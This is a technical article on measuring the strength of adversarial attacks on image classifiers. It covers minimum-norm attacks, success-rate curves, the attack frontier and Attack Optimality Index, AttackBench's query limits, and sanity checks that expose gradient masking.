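DeepFool treats the network as if flat boundaries separated its classes. It computes the shortest step to the nearest boundary, takes it, and repeats from the new point until the label changes. This is quick, but the attack stops at its first success without then shortening the change, so its distances tend to be longer than necessary.

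*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduces FAB, which also approximates the boundary as flat near the current point. Unlike DeepFool, FAB continues after it finds an adversarial example and moves along the boundary towards the original image.

DDN is the attack most similar to FMN, but it works only for ℓ2. Both attacks shrink and expand a radius, but DDN rescales every change to exactly that radius, while FMN rescales only changes that fall outside it. DDN also needs a starting radius from the user and keeps γ fixed. Pintor and colleagues argue that rescaling every change is a problem in other norms, especially ℓ0 and ℓ1, because it limits how well the attack can explore nearby points.

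APGD, short for auto-PGD, removes PGD's fixed step size. It starts with large steps and checks its progress at set points in the run. If progress has stalled, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far. It is one of the components of AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence at one budget:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss
- APGD with the difference-of-logits-ratio loss, a margin divided by another difference between logits, so that multiplying all the logits by a constant has no effect on it
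- FAB, which here only has to find an adversarial example within the budget
- Square, a random search that uses the model's output scores and no gradients

AutoAttack reports robust accuracy at a given budget but not a distance for each image, even though its FAB attack computes distances internally. To draw a curve with it, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (*Adversarial Frontiers*, 2026) had to rerun the whole ensemble at ten budgets for each model and join the points with straight lines.

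In July 2026, the same researchers converted APGD itself into a minimum-norm attack, APGDmin, which gives the whole curve in a single run. It takes its first radius from the linear estimate that FMN uses, then shrinks the radius after a success and expands it after a failure, by amounts that decay on a cosine schedule. The step size changes in proportion to the radius. At each checkpoint, the attack halves the step size and restarts from its best adversarial example. The rest of APGD stays the same for ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and the ℓ1 version keeps the special update and projection of ℓ1-APGD.

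### Counting model passes

Researchers usually measure an attack's computation in queries, but they differ in what they count as a query. A gradient step needs a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradient. Pintor and colleagues count only forward passes, so their FMN runs of 1,000 queries have 1,000 steps. Scionis and colleagues count both kinds, so their limit of 1,000 queries allows 500 steps.

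Counting forward and backward passes, a 500-step FMN run takes 1,000 passes per image and finds a distance that can be used for the entire curve. A 20-step PGD run takes 40 passes, plus one to check the final label, and covers one budget. A more thorough version, with 100 steps and five random starts, takes 5 × 201 = 1,005 passes per budget. The table shows how many passes each version needs when the budgets run up to 32/255.

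| Procedure | Budgets tried per image | Passes, 20-step PGD | Passes, 100-step PGD with five starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single budget | 1 | 41 | 1,005 |
| Binary search to within 0.25/255 | 8 | 328 | 8,040 |
| Grid of 20 budgets | 20 | 820 | 20,100 |
| Grid with a spacing of 0.25/255 | 128 | 5,248 | 128,640 |

The grid figures are maximums because an evaluator who starts from the smallest budget can drop each image once the attack succeeds on it. Even so, binary search takes one-sixteenth as much computation as a grid of the same precision.

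The fixed-budget route can take less compute than the FMN run. A binary search with 20-step PGD takes a third as much, and Dong and colleagues used 20 steps for their white-box curves. But 20 steps from one starting point is a fairly weak attack. With the thorough version of PGD, a single point on the curve takes about as much compute as the whole FMN run. FMN may also need far fewer than 500 steps. On the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, it took 22 forward passes to come within 10% of its final ℓ∞ distance.

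Minimum-norm attacks can also require a lot of computation. Carlini and Wagner compared their penalties using 20 values of $c$ and 10,000 steps for each, a total of 200,000 steps, or 400,000 passes, per image. Pintor and colleagues ran the same attack with nine values and at most 250 steps for each, or at most 4,500 passes per image.

AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence and drops an image as soon as one succeeds, so the number of queries it needs depends on the model. In ℓ2 tests on CIFAR-10, Scionis and colleagues found that it used an average of 195 queries per image on a model that it reduced to 0.0% accuracy and 7,566 on a model that kept 77.1%. An image that survives all four attacks therefore takes nearly 10,000 queries. If an average of half the images survive across the distortion budgets, a ten-point curve takes about 50,000 queries per image.

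### Where the construction goes wrong

A fixed-budget attack can succeed on an image at one budget and fail at a larger one, which can make the plotted success rate dip. The run at the larger budget starts from a different random point, may take longer steps, and can end at a local maximum of the loss where the model still classifies the image correctly.

Zhang and colleagues avoid such dips by pooling the runs and keeping the smallest successful distortion for each image. The rule works equally well for restarts, different settings and different attacks. Scionis and colleagues apply it to runs aimed at each of the nine wrong classes, where the target only guides the search and any wrong label counts as a success.

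Pooling configurations, by taking the best one for each image, can make the measured distances much smaller. Pintor and colleagues ran FMN in 12 configurations on the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues. The best single configuration gave a median ℓ1 distance of 4.28, and pooling lowered it to 3.04.

Pooling doesn't help when a binary search has skipped the relevant budgets. Suppose an attack succeeds on one image at budgets from 4/255 to 5/255, fails between 5/255 and 9/255, and succeeds again from 9/255 upwards. A search that starts at 16/255 succeeds there, fails at 8/255 and never tests a smaller budget. It ends near 9/255, more than twice the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds. If the attack fails at the maximum budget, the search stops immediately and records an infinite distance.

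One-step attacks are especially prone to this problem. FGSM moves the image along a fixed line, so a longer step can pass all the way through a region with a wrong label. Dong and colleagues ran a line search for FGSM before the binary search. A line search that starts from small budgets can find the first crossing if its steps are small enough. For iterative attacks, an evaluator could try a coarse grid of budgets first, then run the binary search just below the smallest budget that succeeds.

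A step size that suits one budget can also be wrong for others. For example, a step size of 2/255 is sensible for 20-step ℓ∞ PGD at a budget of 8/255. At 1/255, each step is as wide as the permitted range, so every value lands at one end of the range or the other and the attack never tests anything in between. At 64/255, 20 steps move a value by at most 40/255, so an attack that starts at the original image cannot reach the edge of the ball. The first problem can make the curve too low at small budgets, and the second can do the same at large ones. Dong and colleagues set the step size to 0.15ε in most of their experiments, so 20 steps add up to 3ε, which is enough to cross the ball at any budget.

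A coarse grid hides the shape of the curve where it rises fastest. In the earlier ten-image example, the eight distances were 1, 2, 2, 4, 5, 9, 12 and 20, in units of 1/255. A grid at 8, 16 and 24 gives success rates of 62.5%, 87.5% and 100%. These rates are correct, but a straight line from zero to the first grid point gives 31% at 4/255, where the true rate is 50%. Straight lines can also overstate the rate. At 18/255 the line gives 90.6%, while the true rate is 87.5%. Holding each measured rate constant until the next grid point never overstates the success rate. Zhang and colleagues tried only a few target distortions for the ℓ2 version of PGD on MNIST, and the resulting curve is visibly a staircase.

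Scionis and colleagues set nine of their ten AutoAttack budgets at percentiles of the distances that their minimum-norm attacks had found. This concentrates the points where the curve is steep, but it requires running a minimum-norm attack first.

### Rounding to 8-bit pixels

Attacks treat pixel values as continuous numbers, but ordinary image files store 8-bit integers. Carlini and Wagner solve the continuous problem and then round each value to the nearest integer, which they say slightly degrades the adversarial example. A minimum-norm attack is particularly vulnerable to rounding because it stops just past the decision boundary, and rounding may push the image back across.

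The effect is largest for models that are easy to attack. The median ℓ∞ distances of 0.002 to 0.003 for Dong and colleagues' undefended CIFAR-10 network are between 0.5/255 and 0.8/255. No 8-bit image can differ from another by less than 1/255 in ℓ∞, and any change smaller than half a step disappears entirely when rounded. Much of that network's curve therefore describes images that nobody could save in an 8-bit file. (Saving them would not make the network safe, however. Carlini and Wagner could make an ImageNet network misclassify an image by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.)

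Small rounding errors add up in ℓ2. If the errors in an image's 3,072 values are spread evenly between −0.5/255 and 0.5/255, their ℓ2 norm is about 0.06, an eighth of RobustBench's ℓ2 limit of 0.5 for CIFAR-10.

An evaluator interested in real image files should round the image first, then check the label and measure the distance. In ℓ∞, the curve then rises only at multiples of 1/255. The comparison $d_i \le \varepsilon$ needs a small numerical tolerance. Otherwise, a change of exactly 8/255 may come out slightly larger in floating-point arithmetic and count as a failure at 8/255.

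### Why a better attack can only raise the curve

Since each distance $d_i$ is an upper bound on the true minimum $r_i$, the measured success rate cannot exceed the true one at any budget:

$$\frac{\#\{i : d_i \le \varepsilon\}}{M} \;\le\; \frac{\#\{i : r_i \le \varepsilon\}}{M}.$$

The inequality depends on the evaluator having checked the label, the pixel range and the distance of the same final image.

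If a new attack finds a smaller distance for some image, the success rate rises at budgets between the new distance and the old one. If the new distance is larger, the evaluator keeps the old one. Adding an attack therefore never lowers the pooled curve. A new attack used alone may do better on some images and worse on others, so its own curve can lie below the old one at some budgets.

FMN's schedule depends on the total number of steps, so a 1,000-step run takes a different path from a 100-step run and can finish with a larger distance on some images. Continuing a single run, however, cannot increase the distance, because the attack keeps its best result so far. Scionis and colleagues recorded that result every ten queries, which let them draw curves for different query limits from the same run.

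The list of distances alone is not enough to determine how far they are from the true minimums. A proven lower bound on each distance would give an upper bound on the ASR curve, but Carlini and Wagner consider such proofs much harder in practice than attacking the model. Pooling similar attacks may still leave the distances above the true minimums. Pintor and colleagues warn that most attacks are small variations on the same technique and tend to fail together.

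The inequality can still settle some comparisons early. Scionis and colleagues measured one CIFAR-10 defence with 12,000 queries per image and a second with 4,000. The second defence's accuracy curve was already lower at every ℓ∞ budget, and more queries could not raise it, so they rejected it without running the other 8,000. However, a stronger attack might also lower the first defence's curve, possibly below the second's.

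## Comparing attacks on the same model

Researchers who propose a new attack usually run it and some older attacks on the same model and report which does best. The clearest result is dominance. Attack A dominates attack B on a model if its success rate is at least as high at every budget and higher at one or more:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_A(\varepsilon) \ge \mathrm{ASR}_B(\varepsilon) \quad \text{for every } \varepsilon \ge 0, \text{ with } > \text{ for some } \varepsilon.$$

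The same test works on the distances. It sorts each attack's distances from smallest to largest and compares the two lists position by position. A dominates B if A's distance is never larger than B's at the same position and is smaller at least once. B then cannot beat A on success rate at any distortion limit, or on median or mean distance, whichever of these a paper reports.

### When two curves cross

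Suppose we run two attacks, A and B, on the ten images used earlier, eight of which the model classifies correctly. A finds the distances from the original example, and B finds slightly different ones, again in units of 1/255.

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 12 | 20 |
| Attack B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 11 | 24 |

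In sorted order, B's distances are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 10, 11 and 24. A's distances are no larger than B's in every position except the seventh, where A has 12 and B has 11. The curves therefore cross, and neither attack dominates. At 5/255, A has defeated five images and B four. At 8/255, each has defeated five, and at 11/255, B has defeated seven and A six. Three papers that each tested a different one of these budgets could correctly report three different results.

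One attack can also dominate another without finding the smaller change on every image. If A had defeated image 7 at 11/255, it would dominate B, but B would still find the smaller change on images 2 and 5.

Crossings occur with real attacks too. *Performance Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) plots success rate against ℓ2 distortion for BIM and its momentum variant, MIA, on CIFAR-10. The curves cross near a success rate of 100%. MIA is better at distortions below the crossing and BIM above it, so the ranking depends on the distortion at which the attacks are compared.

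More recently, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) introduced an attack in *SDM* that first lowers the probability of the correct class and then raises that of the most probable incorrect class. They compared SDM with PGD, APGD and the Carlini and Wagner attack on an adversarially trained network, at six ℓ∞ and six ℓ2 budgets. The table gives their CIFAR-10 success rates for SDM and APGD.

| ℓ∞ budget | APGD | SDM | ℓ2 budget | APGD | SDM |
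|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 31.81% | 33.21% | 0.5 | 36.86% | 38.17% |
| 8/255 | 57.28% | 58.79% | 1.0 | 71.95% | 72.64% |
| 12/255 | 79.79% | 80.16% | 1.5 | 93.12% | 92.59% |
| 16/255 | 92.93% | 92.63% | 2.0 | 98.94% | 98.72% |
| 20/255 | 98.27% | 97.92% | 2.5 | 99.93% | 99.85% |
| 24/255 | 99.60% | 99.46% | 3.0 | 99.99% | 99.98% |

In Liu and colleagues' own results, APGD has a higher success rate than SDM from 16/255 upward in ℓ∞ and from 1.5 upward in ℓ2, although they write that SDM has the highest rate at every budget. At those budgets, the gap is at most 0.53 percentage points and both attacks defeat more than 92% of the images. SDM is still the stronger of the two at 8/255, but it does not dominate APGD. APGD does at least as well as PGD at all twelve budgets, so it dominates PGD on this model, as far as these measurements go.

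*Sequential Difference Maximization* (2025), an earlier paper on the same attack, compared attacks at only one budget per norm, 8/255 and 1.0, and SDM ranked first in every comparison. Both budgets are below the crossings in the table, so these comparisons could not have revealed them. Averaging across budgets can also hide a crossing. Liu and colleagues report that in ℓ∞, SDM leads APGD by an average of 0.80 points across CIFAR-10 and its 100-class counterpart, CIFAR-100. About 90% of that lead comes from the two smallest budgets.

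These success rates probably include images that the model misclassified before the attack, in which case they correspond to one minus robust accuracy. The same paper lists rates of 21% to 49% on ImageNet with no attack, and the 2025 paper calls its measure an error rate. Including the misclassified images adds the same number of successes to every attack. This does not change the order of the attacks or where their curves cross, but it makes the gaps between them smaller than they are among correctly classified images.

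### Choosing settings for each budget

Wu and colleagues surveyed papers on new attacks and found that most compare attacks at one or a few points on the curve, and use full curves only as supporting evidence, if at all. They also identified a second reason why papers disagree. The best step size or other setting can change with the distortion, so two evaluators who choose different settings can get opposite results from the same pair of attacks.

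Their remedy, Piece-wise Sampling Curving (PSC), has four steps:

1. State the range of distortions over which to compare the attacks.
2. Divide the range into equal bins.
3. Run each attack with many settings and keep its best result in each bin.
4. Fit a curve through these points and compute the area under it.

The third step assumes an attacker who knows which settings work best at each distortion. Wu and colleagues describe one who makes small changes while the system is monitored and larger ones when it isn't. This attacker could practice on a simulation beforehand and prepare settings for each situation.

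Evaluators can also choose an attack's settings once for the whole dataset or separately for each image. Pintor and colleagues compared the two, choosing each image's setting from 10 to 16 runs. They consider the per-image comparison fairer but more computationally demanding and less practical. A choice per image can never do worse than a choice per bin from the same runs, because it can pick the best run for each image.

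### What the fitted curve and its area leave open

By default, PSC fits a polynomial of order five. Wu and colleagues found that lower orders gave curves that went below 0% and above 100%, and that this problem disappeared at order five in their experiments. An order-five curve can still exceed 100% on other data. Suppose the best success rates at six evenly spaced budgets are 0%, 50%, 100%, 100%, 100% and 100%. The only polynomial of order five or less that passes through all six points reaches 103.7% halfway between the third and fourth points and falls to 97.1% halfway between the fourth and fifth.

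A fitted polynomial can rise above 100% or fall as distortion grows, which a cumulative success rate cannot do. No choice of order fixes this in general, because a non-constant polynomial cannot stay flat over an interval, and a real curve stays flat once the attack has defeated every image. PSC offers the alternative of joining the sampled points with straight lines, which stay between 0% and 100% and never fall if the sampled rates never do. An evaluator who has a distance for every image doesn't need to fit anything, since the distances already determine the curve.

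The area has a different weakness, which is that it depends on the range. If straight lines join the CIFAR-10 points in the table above, SDM's ℓ∞ curve averages 0.37 percentage points higher than APGD's from 4/255 to 24/255, but APGD's averages 0.18 points higher from 12/255 to 24/255. The order also reverses in the worked example, where A has the larger area under its success curve from 0 to 20/255 and B has the larger area from 10/255 to 20/255. Wu and colleagues ask evaluators to state the range, which makes a result checkable but still lets evaluators choose the range.

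Even with an agreed range, the area under the curve weights every budget in it equally. When one attack dominates, the weighting doesn't change which attack ranks higher. When the curves cross, the area shows which attack is better on average if all budgets matter equally, but few attackers care about all budgets equally.

### The attack frontier

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, take both the range and the standard of comparison from the attacks themselves. For each image, they keep the smallest distance found by any attack in the pool:

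$$d_{a^*}(x) = \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} d_a(x),$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the pool and $a^*$ stands for the imaginary attack that always picks the best result. The accuracy curve of $a^*$ is the attack frontier, a name that Scionis and colleagues introduced in 2026.

For each of the eight images, the smaller of the distances found by attacks A and B is 1, 1, 2, 4, 4, 9, 11 and 20, respectively. The table shows how many images each attack has succeeded on at each budget where a count changes.

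| Budget (1/255) | Attack A | Attack B | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 9 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 10 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 11 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 12 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 20 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| 24 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The frontier is at least as high as both attacks' curves at every budget, and higher than both at 1/255 and 4/255. At 1/255, A and B each succeed on one image, but A succeeds on image 1 and B on image 2. Plotting only the two attacks' curves would show a tie at that budget and hide that they succeed on different images.

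Liu and colleagues published overlaps between attacks that show the size of this effect at 8/255. PGD and the Carlini and Wagner attack had nearly equal success rates on their CIFAR-10 model, 56.55% and 56.28%. Both succeeded on 54.71% of the images, PGD alone on another 1.84%, and the Carlini and Wagner attack alone on another 1.57%. Counting every image on which either attack succeeded gives 58.12%, which is higher than APGD's rate and not far below SDM's. But the two attacks together used twice as many iterations as APGD or SDM.

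### The Attack Optimality Index

To score an attack against the frontier, Cinà and colleagues use the area under its accuracy curve. In the notation of Scionis and colleagues, who call it AUREC, the area for attack $a$ is

$$\mathrm{AUREC}_a = \int_0^{\varepsilon_{\min}} \rho_a(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon,$$

where $\rho_a(\varepsilon)$ is the robust accuracy under that attack and $\varepsilon_{\min}$ is the smallest budget at which the frontier reaches zero accuracy. A stronger attack has a smaller area. The Attack Optimality Index (AOI) then compares the area that the attack has removed with the area that the frontier removes:

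$$\mathrm{AOI}(a) = \frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min} - \mathrm{AUREC}_a}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min} - \mathrm{AUREC}_{a^*}}.$$

Here $\rho(0)$ is the clean accuracy, so $\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min}$ is the area that would remain if the attack achieved nothing. An attack with an AOI of 1 matches the frontier at every budget, and one with an AOI of 0 defeats nothing before $\varepsilon_{\min}$. (AttackBench calls the score "local optimality". Its printed formula has the accuracy at the end of the range in place of $\rho(0)$, but its text describes clean accuracy.)

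In the example, $\varepsilon_{\min}$ is 20 and the clean accuracy is 0.8, so the starting area is 16. Each correctly classified image adds its distance, capped at 20, divided by ten. A's distances add up to 55, which gives an area of 5.5. B's add up to 57 after the cap reduces 24 to 20, which gives 5.7, and the frontier's add up to 52, which gives 5.2. The scores are

$$\mathrm{AOI}(A) = \frac{16 - 5.5}{16 - 5.2} \approx 0.972, \qquad \mathrm{AOI}(B) = \frac{16 - 5.7}{16 - 5.2} \approx 0.954.$$

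A simpler reading follows from the conversion between accuracy and success rate. Since $\rho(0) - \rho_a(\varepsilon)$ equals $\rho(0)\cdot\mathrm{ASR}_a(\varepsilon)$, the clean accuracy cancels and

$$\mathrm{AOI}(a) = \frac{\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\min}} \mathrm{ASR}_a(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon}{\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\min}} \mathrm{ASR}_{a^*}(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon}.$$

The index is the ratio of the area under the attack's success curve to the area under the frontier's. It is the same whether the evaluator divides the number of successes by all ten images or only by the eight the model classified correctly.

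On a single model, the AOI ranks attacks exactly as the area up to $\varepsilon_{\min}$ does. It also puts scores on a common scale, so they can be averaged over models with different clean accuracies and levels of robustness. AttackBench ranks attacks by this average, which Cinà and colleagues call "global optimality".

The range no longer depends on an evaluator's preference, but it does depend on the hardest image. If both attacks had needed 40/255 to succeed on image 8, $\varepsilon_{\min}$ would be 40, and A's AOI would rise to 0.988 and B's to 0.980 with no change on the other seven images. One very robust image therefore pushes all the scores towards 1 and makes the attacks look more alike. Because of the cap, B would also score the same on the original images if it had failed on image 8 altogether instead of succeeding at 24/255.

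An attack's AOI also depends on the other attacks in the pool, so a high AOI means only that those attacks rarely did better. An attack alone in a pool always scores 1 if it eventually makes the model misclassify every image, and its score can fall when someone adds a stronger attack.

### AttackBench and equal query limits

Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench because papers compared new attacks with old ones on different models, with different code and with different amounts of computation. They tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six software libraries and the original authors' code. The targets were five CIFAR-10 models, including one without a defence, and four ImageNet models. The attacks ran on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and on 5,000 from ImageNet. That makes 510 experiments on CIFAR-10 and, after the researchers had dropped the weaker implementations, 140 on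 ImageNet. (The paper gives a total of 815, which these figures do not explain.)

Every attack could use at most 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting both forward and backward passes. A limit on iterations would have been less fair, because the number of passes per iteration varies. Some implementations compute the gradients of two logits separately and need two backward passes for each forward one. Others restart several times or search for their own settings, and each restart or trial uses more passes.

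AttackBench enforces the limit without changing an attack's code by wrapping the model in a counter. Once an image's 2,000 passes are used up, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack can keep running but makes no progress. The wrapper also stores the best adversarial example seen, because some implementations return their last attempt even when an earlier one was better.

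Fixed-budget attacks must split the 2,000 passes among several budgets. In ℓ∞, the search starts at 1/255 and doubles the budget after each failure or halves it after each success, until it finds one budget that works and one that doesn't. It then runs a binary search between them. The search allows ten runs, so each gets 200 passes, or 100 gradient steps. The table gives the two highest average AOIs on CIFAR-10 for each norm, on a scale from 0 to 100.

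| Norm | Best attack | Second |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero, 98.4 | FMN, 85.3 |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD, 93.2 | APGD (ℓ1 version), 90.9 |
| ℓ2 | DDN, 92.9 | APGD, 92.9 |
| ℓ∞ | APGD (targeted version), 97.6 | APGD, 97.5 |

σ-zero is an attack made specifically for ℓ0, and PDPGD is a minimum-norm attack that works in all four norms. The targeted version of APGD tries several wrong classes and keeps the best result.

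APGD did better in ℓ∞ than every attack designed to find minimum distances, even though it is a fixed-budget attack and could use only a tenth of its passes on each budget. FMN was not among the five best ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, although it had beaten the ℓ∞ attacks that Pintor and colleagues compared it with in 2021. That comparison did not include APGD. Researchers choose which attacks to compare with their own, so beating a short list is little evidence that an attack would beat those left out.

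The choice of software sometimes mattered more than the choice of attack. The ℓ1 version of APGD scored 90.9 in its original code but about 26 in another library, which restarted the attack five times at each budget and ran out of passes before trying smaller budgets. On ImageNet, the ℓ∞ version scored 97 in *Adversarial Library* and 39.1 in the original code, which used a different default loss function. A large reported improvement over "APGD" may therefore be due to a weak implementation of it.

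Giving every attack the same limit on passes makes comparisons fairer but also affects the results. Most implementations of the Carlini and Wagner attack use far more than 2,000 passes by default, so Cinà and colleagues had to shorten it, and its scores apply only to the shorter version. Rankings can change with the limit, as they can with the distortion budget. When Liu and colleagues varied the number of iterations from 10 to 1,000 at a fixed distortion, APGD did badly with 20 or fewer, and its performance levelled off only after 500.

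Attacks that make the same number of passes can also differ in running time. In the ℓ∞ tests on CIFAR-10, the original APGD code averaged 1,530 passes per image and *Adversarial Library*'s PGD averaged 1,990, yet APGD took two and a half times as long. Pass counts are still the better basis for comparison, since running times also depend on the hardware and the quality of the code.

Tuning is harder to account for, because an attack that gets the best of twelve runs per image uses twelve times the computation of an attack that gets one, even if each run obeys the limit. Pintor and colleagues dealt with this by giving every attack in their comparison 10 to 16 runs of at least 1,000 forward passes each.

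### Ensembles under a query limit

None of the attacks in AttackBench reached a score of 100, so each missed smaller distances that another attack found. Running the whole pool on every new model would find them but would take many queries. Scionis and colleagues therefore looked for the combination of attacks that comes closest to the frontier within a fixed total number of queries.

The pool has seven minimum-norm attacks: FMN, DDN, ALMA, σ-zero, PDPGD, the related PDGD, and APGDmin. Not every attack covers every norm. Each can run from the original image, from random starting points if it supports them, or towards each of the nine most likely wrong classes, with up to 1,000 queries per run. The frontier is the result of running all of these configurations for the full 1,000 queries.

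A greedy procedure divides the queries. It starts with no attacks and considers every way of giving one run more queries, in steps of 100. For each option, it computes the gain in average AOI per extra query,

$$g = \frac{\overline{\mathrm{AOI}}(\text{after}) - \overline{\mathrm{AOI}}(\text{before})}{\text{extra queries}},$$

takes the option with the largest gain, and repeats until the limit is reached or nothing helps. The rule rewards attacks that complement those already chosen. In the ten-image example, B alone has an AOI of 0.954, but after A it can add only 0.028. A near copy of A would score almost 0.972 alone and add almost nothing.

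Greedy choices can miss the best combination. If A needed 1,000 queries and B 500, with no shorter runs available, B would offer the larger gain per query, so the procedure would choose it first. Under a total limit of 1,000 queries, A would then no longer fit, and the procedure would end at 0.954, although A alone would have reached 0.972. Scionis and colleagues therefore call their procedure a heuristic. The loss is probably smaller when there are many short runs to choose from.

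They chose the combinations on 17 robust models and tested them on 13 others, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet, using 1,000 images for each. Testing on other models matters because a combination tuned to particular models might do well only on those. The average AOI on the two groups never differed by more than 0.4 percentage points.

An ensemble does not necessarily include the best single attack. DDN ranked first in ℓ2 on AttackBench, but the ℓ2 ensembles give it no queries and rely on PDGD, ALMA and two versions of APGDmin. The two studies used different models and pools of attacks, so DDN may have been weaker in the ensemble study. It may also have succeeded mainly on images where the other attacks also succeeded.

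Scionis and colleagues compared the ensembles with AutoAttack on the AOI over the whole curve and on robust accuracy at AutoAttack's usual budgets. Those budgets are 12 in ℓ1, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 8/255 in ℓ∞ for CIFAR-10, and 40, 3.0 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The table gives the results for the 13 held-out models with 12,000 queries per image.

| Norm | AOI at least as high as AutoAttack's | Accuracy at the usual budget at least as low | Average difference in accuracy |
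|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | ensemble 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | ensemble 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | ensemble 0.2 points higher |

Lower accuracy means a stronger attack, so the ensembles do best in ℓ2. Much of that lead comes from ImageNet. On the eight CIFAR-10 models, the average difference in ℓ2 is 0.7 points.

In ℓ∞, AutoAttack stays slightly ahead at its usual budget of 8/255. On the eight held-out CIFAR-10 models, the ensemble finds a lower accuracy than AutoAttack on one, the same accuracy on four and a higher accuracy on three. The largest gap is 51.5% against AutoAttack's 51.0%. Going from 4,000 to 12,000 queries lowers the ensemble's measured accuracy by at most 0.1 points on any of these models. AutoAttack also uses fewer queries, averaging at most 6,691 per image on any of the 13 models. Anyone who needs only the accuracy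 at 8/255 has little reason to replace AutoAttack.

The AOI results in ℓ∞ look better for the ensembles, but they depend on the straight lines that join AutoAttack's measured points. Wherever a line runs above the true accuracy curve, it adds to AutoAttack's area and lowers its AOI. The scores are also very close. On one held-out CIFAR-10 model, AutoAttack found the lower accuracy at 8/255 (66.5% against the ensemble's 66.7%) but had the lower AOI (99.46 against 99.63). The ensemble may have been stronger at other budgets, or the straight lines may account for some or all of the difference. Running AutoAttack at more budgets could settle this.

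## Signs in the curve that an evaluation has failed

When an attack succeeds on few images, the defence may be strong or the attack may be weak. Scionis and colleagues point out that a model's accuracy under AutoAttack at a single budget cannot distinguish these explanations. The shape of the whole curve often can. Suppose attacks on two models both succeed on 20% of images at 8/255. As the budget grows, the success rate on the first model rises to 100% at 60/255, while the rate on the second levels off at 25%, however large the budget becomes. A strong defence could produce the first curve, but the second must be wrong, because a large enough budget lets the attacker replace the image with any other, including one that the model puts in a different class.

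Carlini and colleagues recommend sanity tests that compare a measured result with something that must hold for a perfect attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists five similar signs. If a test fails, the evaluator has to improve the attack before drawing any conclusion about the defence.

### Tests at larger budgets

Success should rise with the budget, since a budget of 8/255 permits every change that 4/255 permits. Evaluators have to check this with a separate run at each budget, because a curve built from each image's smallest successful distortion hides any dips. Small dips can be due to chance. A success rate that hardly changes while the budget doubles or triples is more worrying.

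An unbounded attack should succeed on every image. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 1 lets the attack produce any image, so a perfect attack fails only if the model gives every image the same label. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend extending the horizontal axis until the curve reaches 100%. A plot that stops at 16/255 may not show whether the curve levels off below 100%.

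Robust accuracy should fall to the level of random guessing or lower by an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, because an attacker can then turn any image into the same uniform grey. The model gives that grey image one label, which is correct for only one of the ten classes. CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of images in each class, so robust accuracy on the full test set cannot exceed 10% at this budget. The grey image sets limits in other norms too. In ℓ2, every CIFAR-10 image is within 0.5 × √3,072 ≈ 27.7 of it, so the same 10% limit applies at that budget.

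These limits are loose. Carlini and colleagues note that ℓ∞ noise of 0.2, or 51/255, makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognizable, so accuracy far above 10% at that budget would be suspicious even though it is not mathematically impossible. For MNIST, they derive a tighter limit from the data. The median ℓ2 distance from a digit to the nearest image with a different label is less than 9, so they consider any claim that attacks need a larger median distortion infeasible.

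### Tests against other attacks

An iterative attack such as PGD can take the same step as a one-step attack such as FGSM and then continue, so if FGSM defeats more images, PGD is probably stuck or badly configured. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss on a single image against the number of iterations. The loss should move in the attacker's favour at most steps, and if it doesn't, a smaller step size may help.

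White-box attacks should beat gradient-free attacks, transfer attacks and random noise, because a white-box attacker could run any of those as well. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking this image by image. Suppose a gradient attack defeats 60 of 100 images and a transfer attack defeats 45, including 15 on which the gradient attack failed. The averages are in the expected order, but the true success rate is at least 75%, and the evaluator should find out what those 15 images have in common. For random noise, they suggest trying a few hundred thousand points around each of about a hundred images.

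Doubling the number of iterations should barely change an attack's success rate. Carlini and colleagues found that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 generally converge within 100 to 1,000 iterations, although they cite a case that needed a million. They see few realistic settings in which an attacker could run 100 iterations but not 1,000. Athalye and colleagues similarly argue that a model is not more robust just because attacking it takes ten seconds instead of one.

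Carlini and colleagues also recommend a control experiment that needs no second attack. The evaluator removes the defence's protective components and attacks the remaining model. If that model still looks robust, the attack isn't working.

### Gradient masking in one dimension

Gradient masking causes many of these failures. It makes a model's gradients useless to an attack but does not remove the adversarial examples.

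Take a model with a single input $x$ and a score $s(x) = 3.5 - x$, which gives the correct label as long as the score is positive. The original input is 0. The slope is −1 everywhere, so a gradient attack moves to the right and succeeds once it passes 3.5. Now add a "defence" that rounds the input down to a whole number first:

$$s(x) = 3.5 - \lfloor x \rfloor.$$

The score now falls in steps and first becomes negative at $x = 4$. The defence has slightly increased the minimum distance, from 3.5 to 4. But the slope is now zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it is undefined. PGD multiplies its step size by the sign of the slope, so it never moves from its starting point of 0. The measured success rate is 0% at every budget, while the true curve jumps to 100% at a budget of 4.

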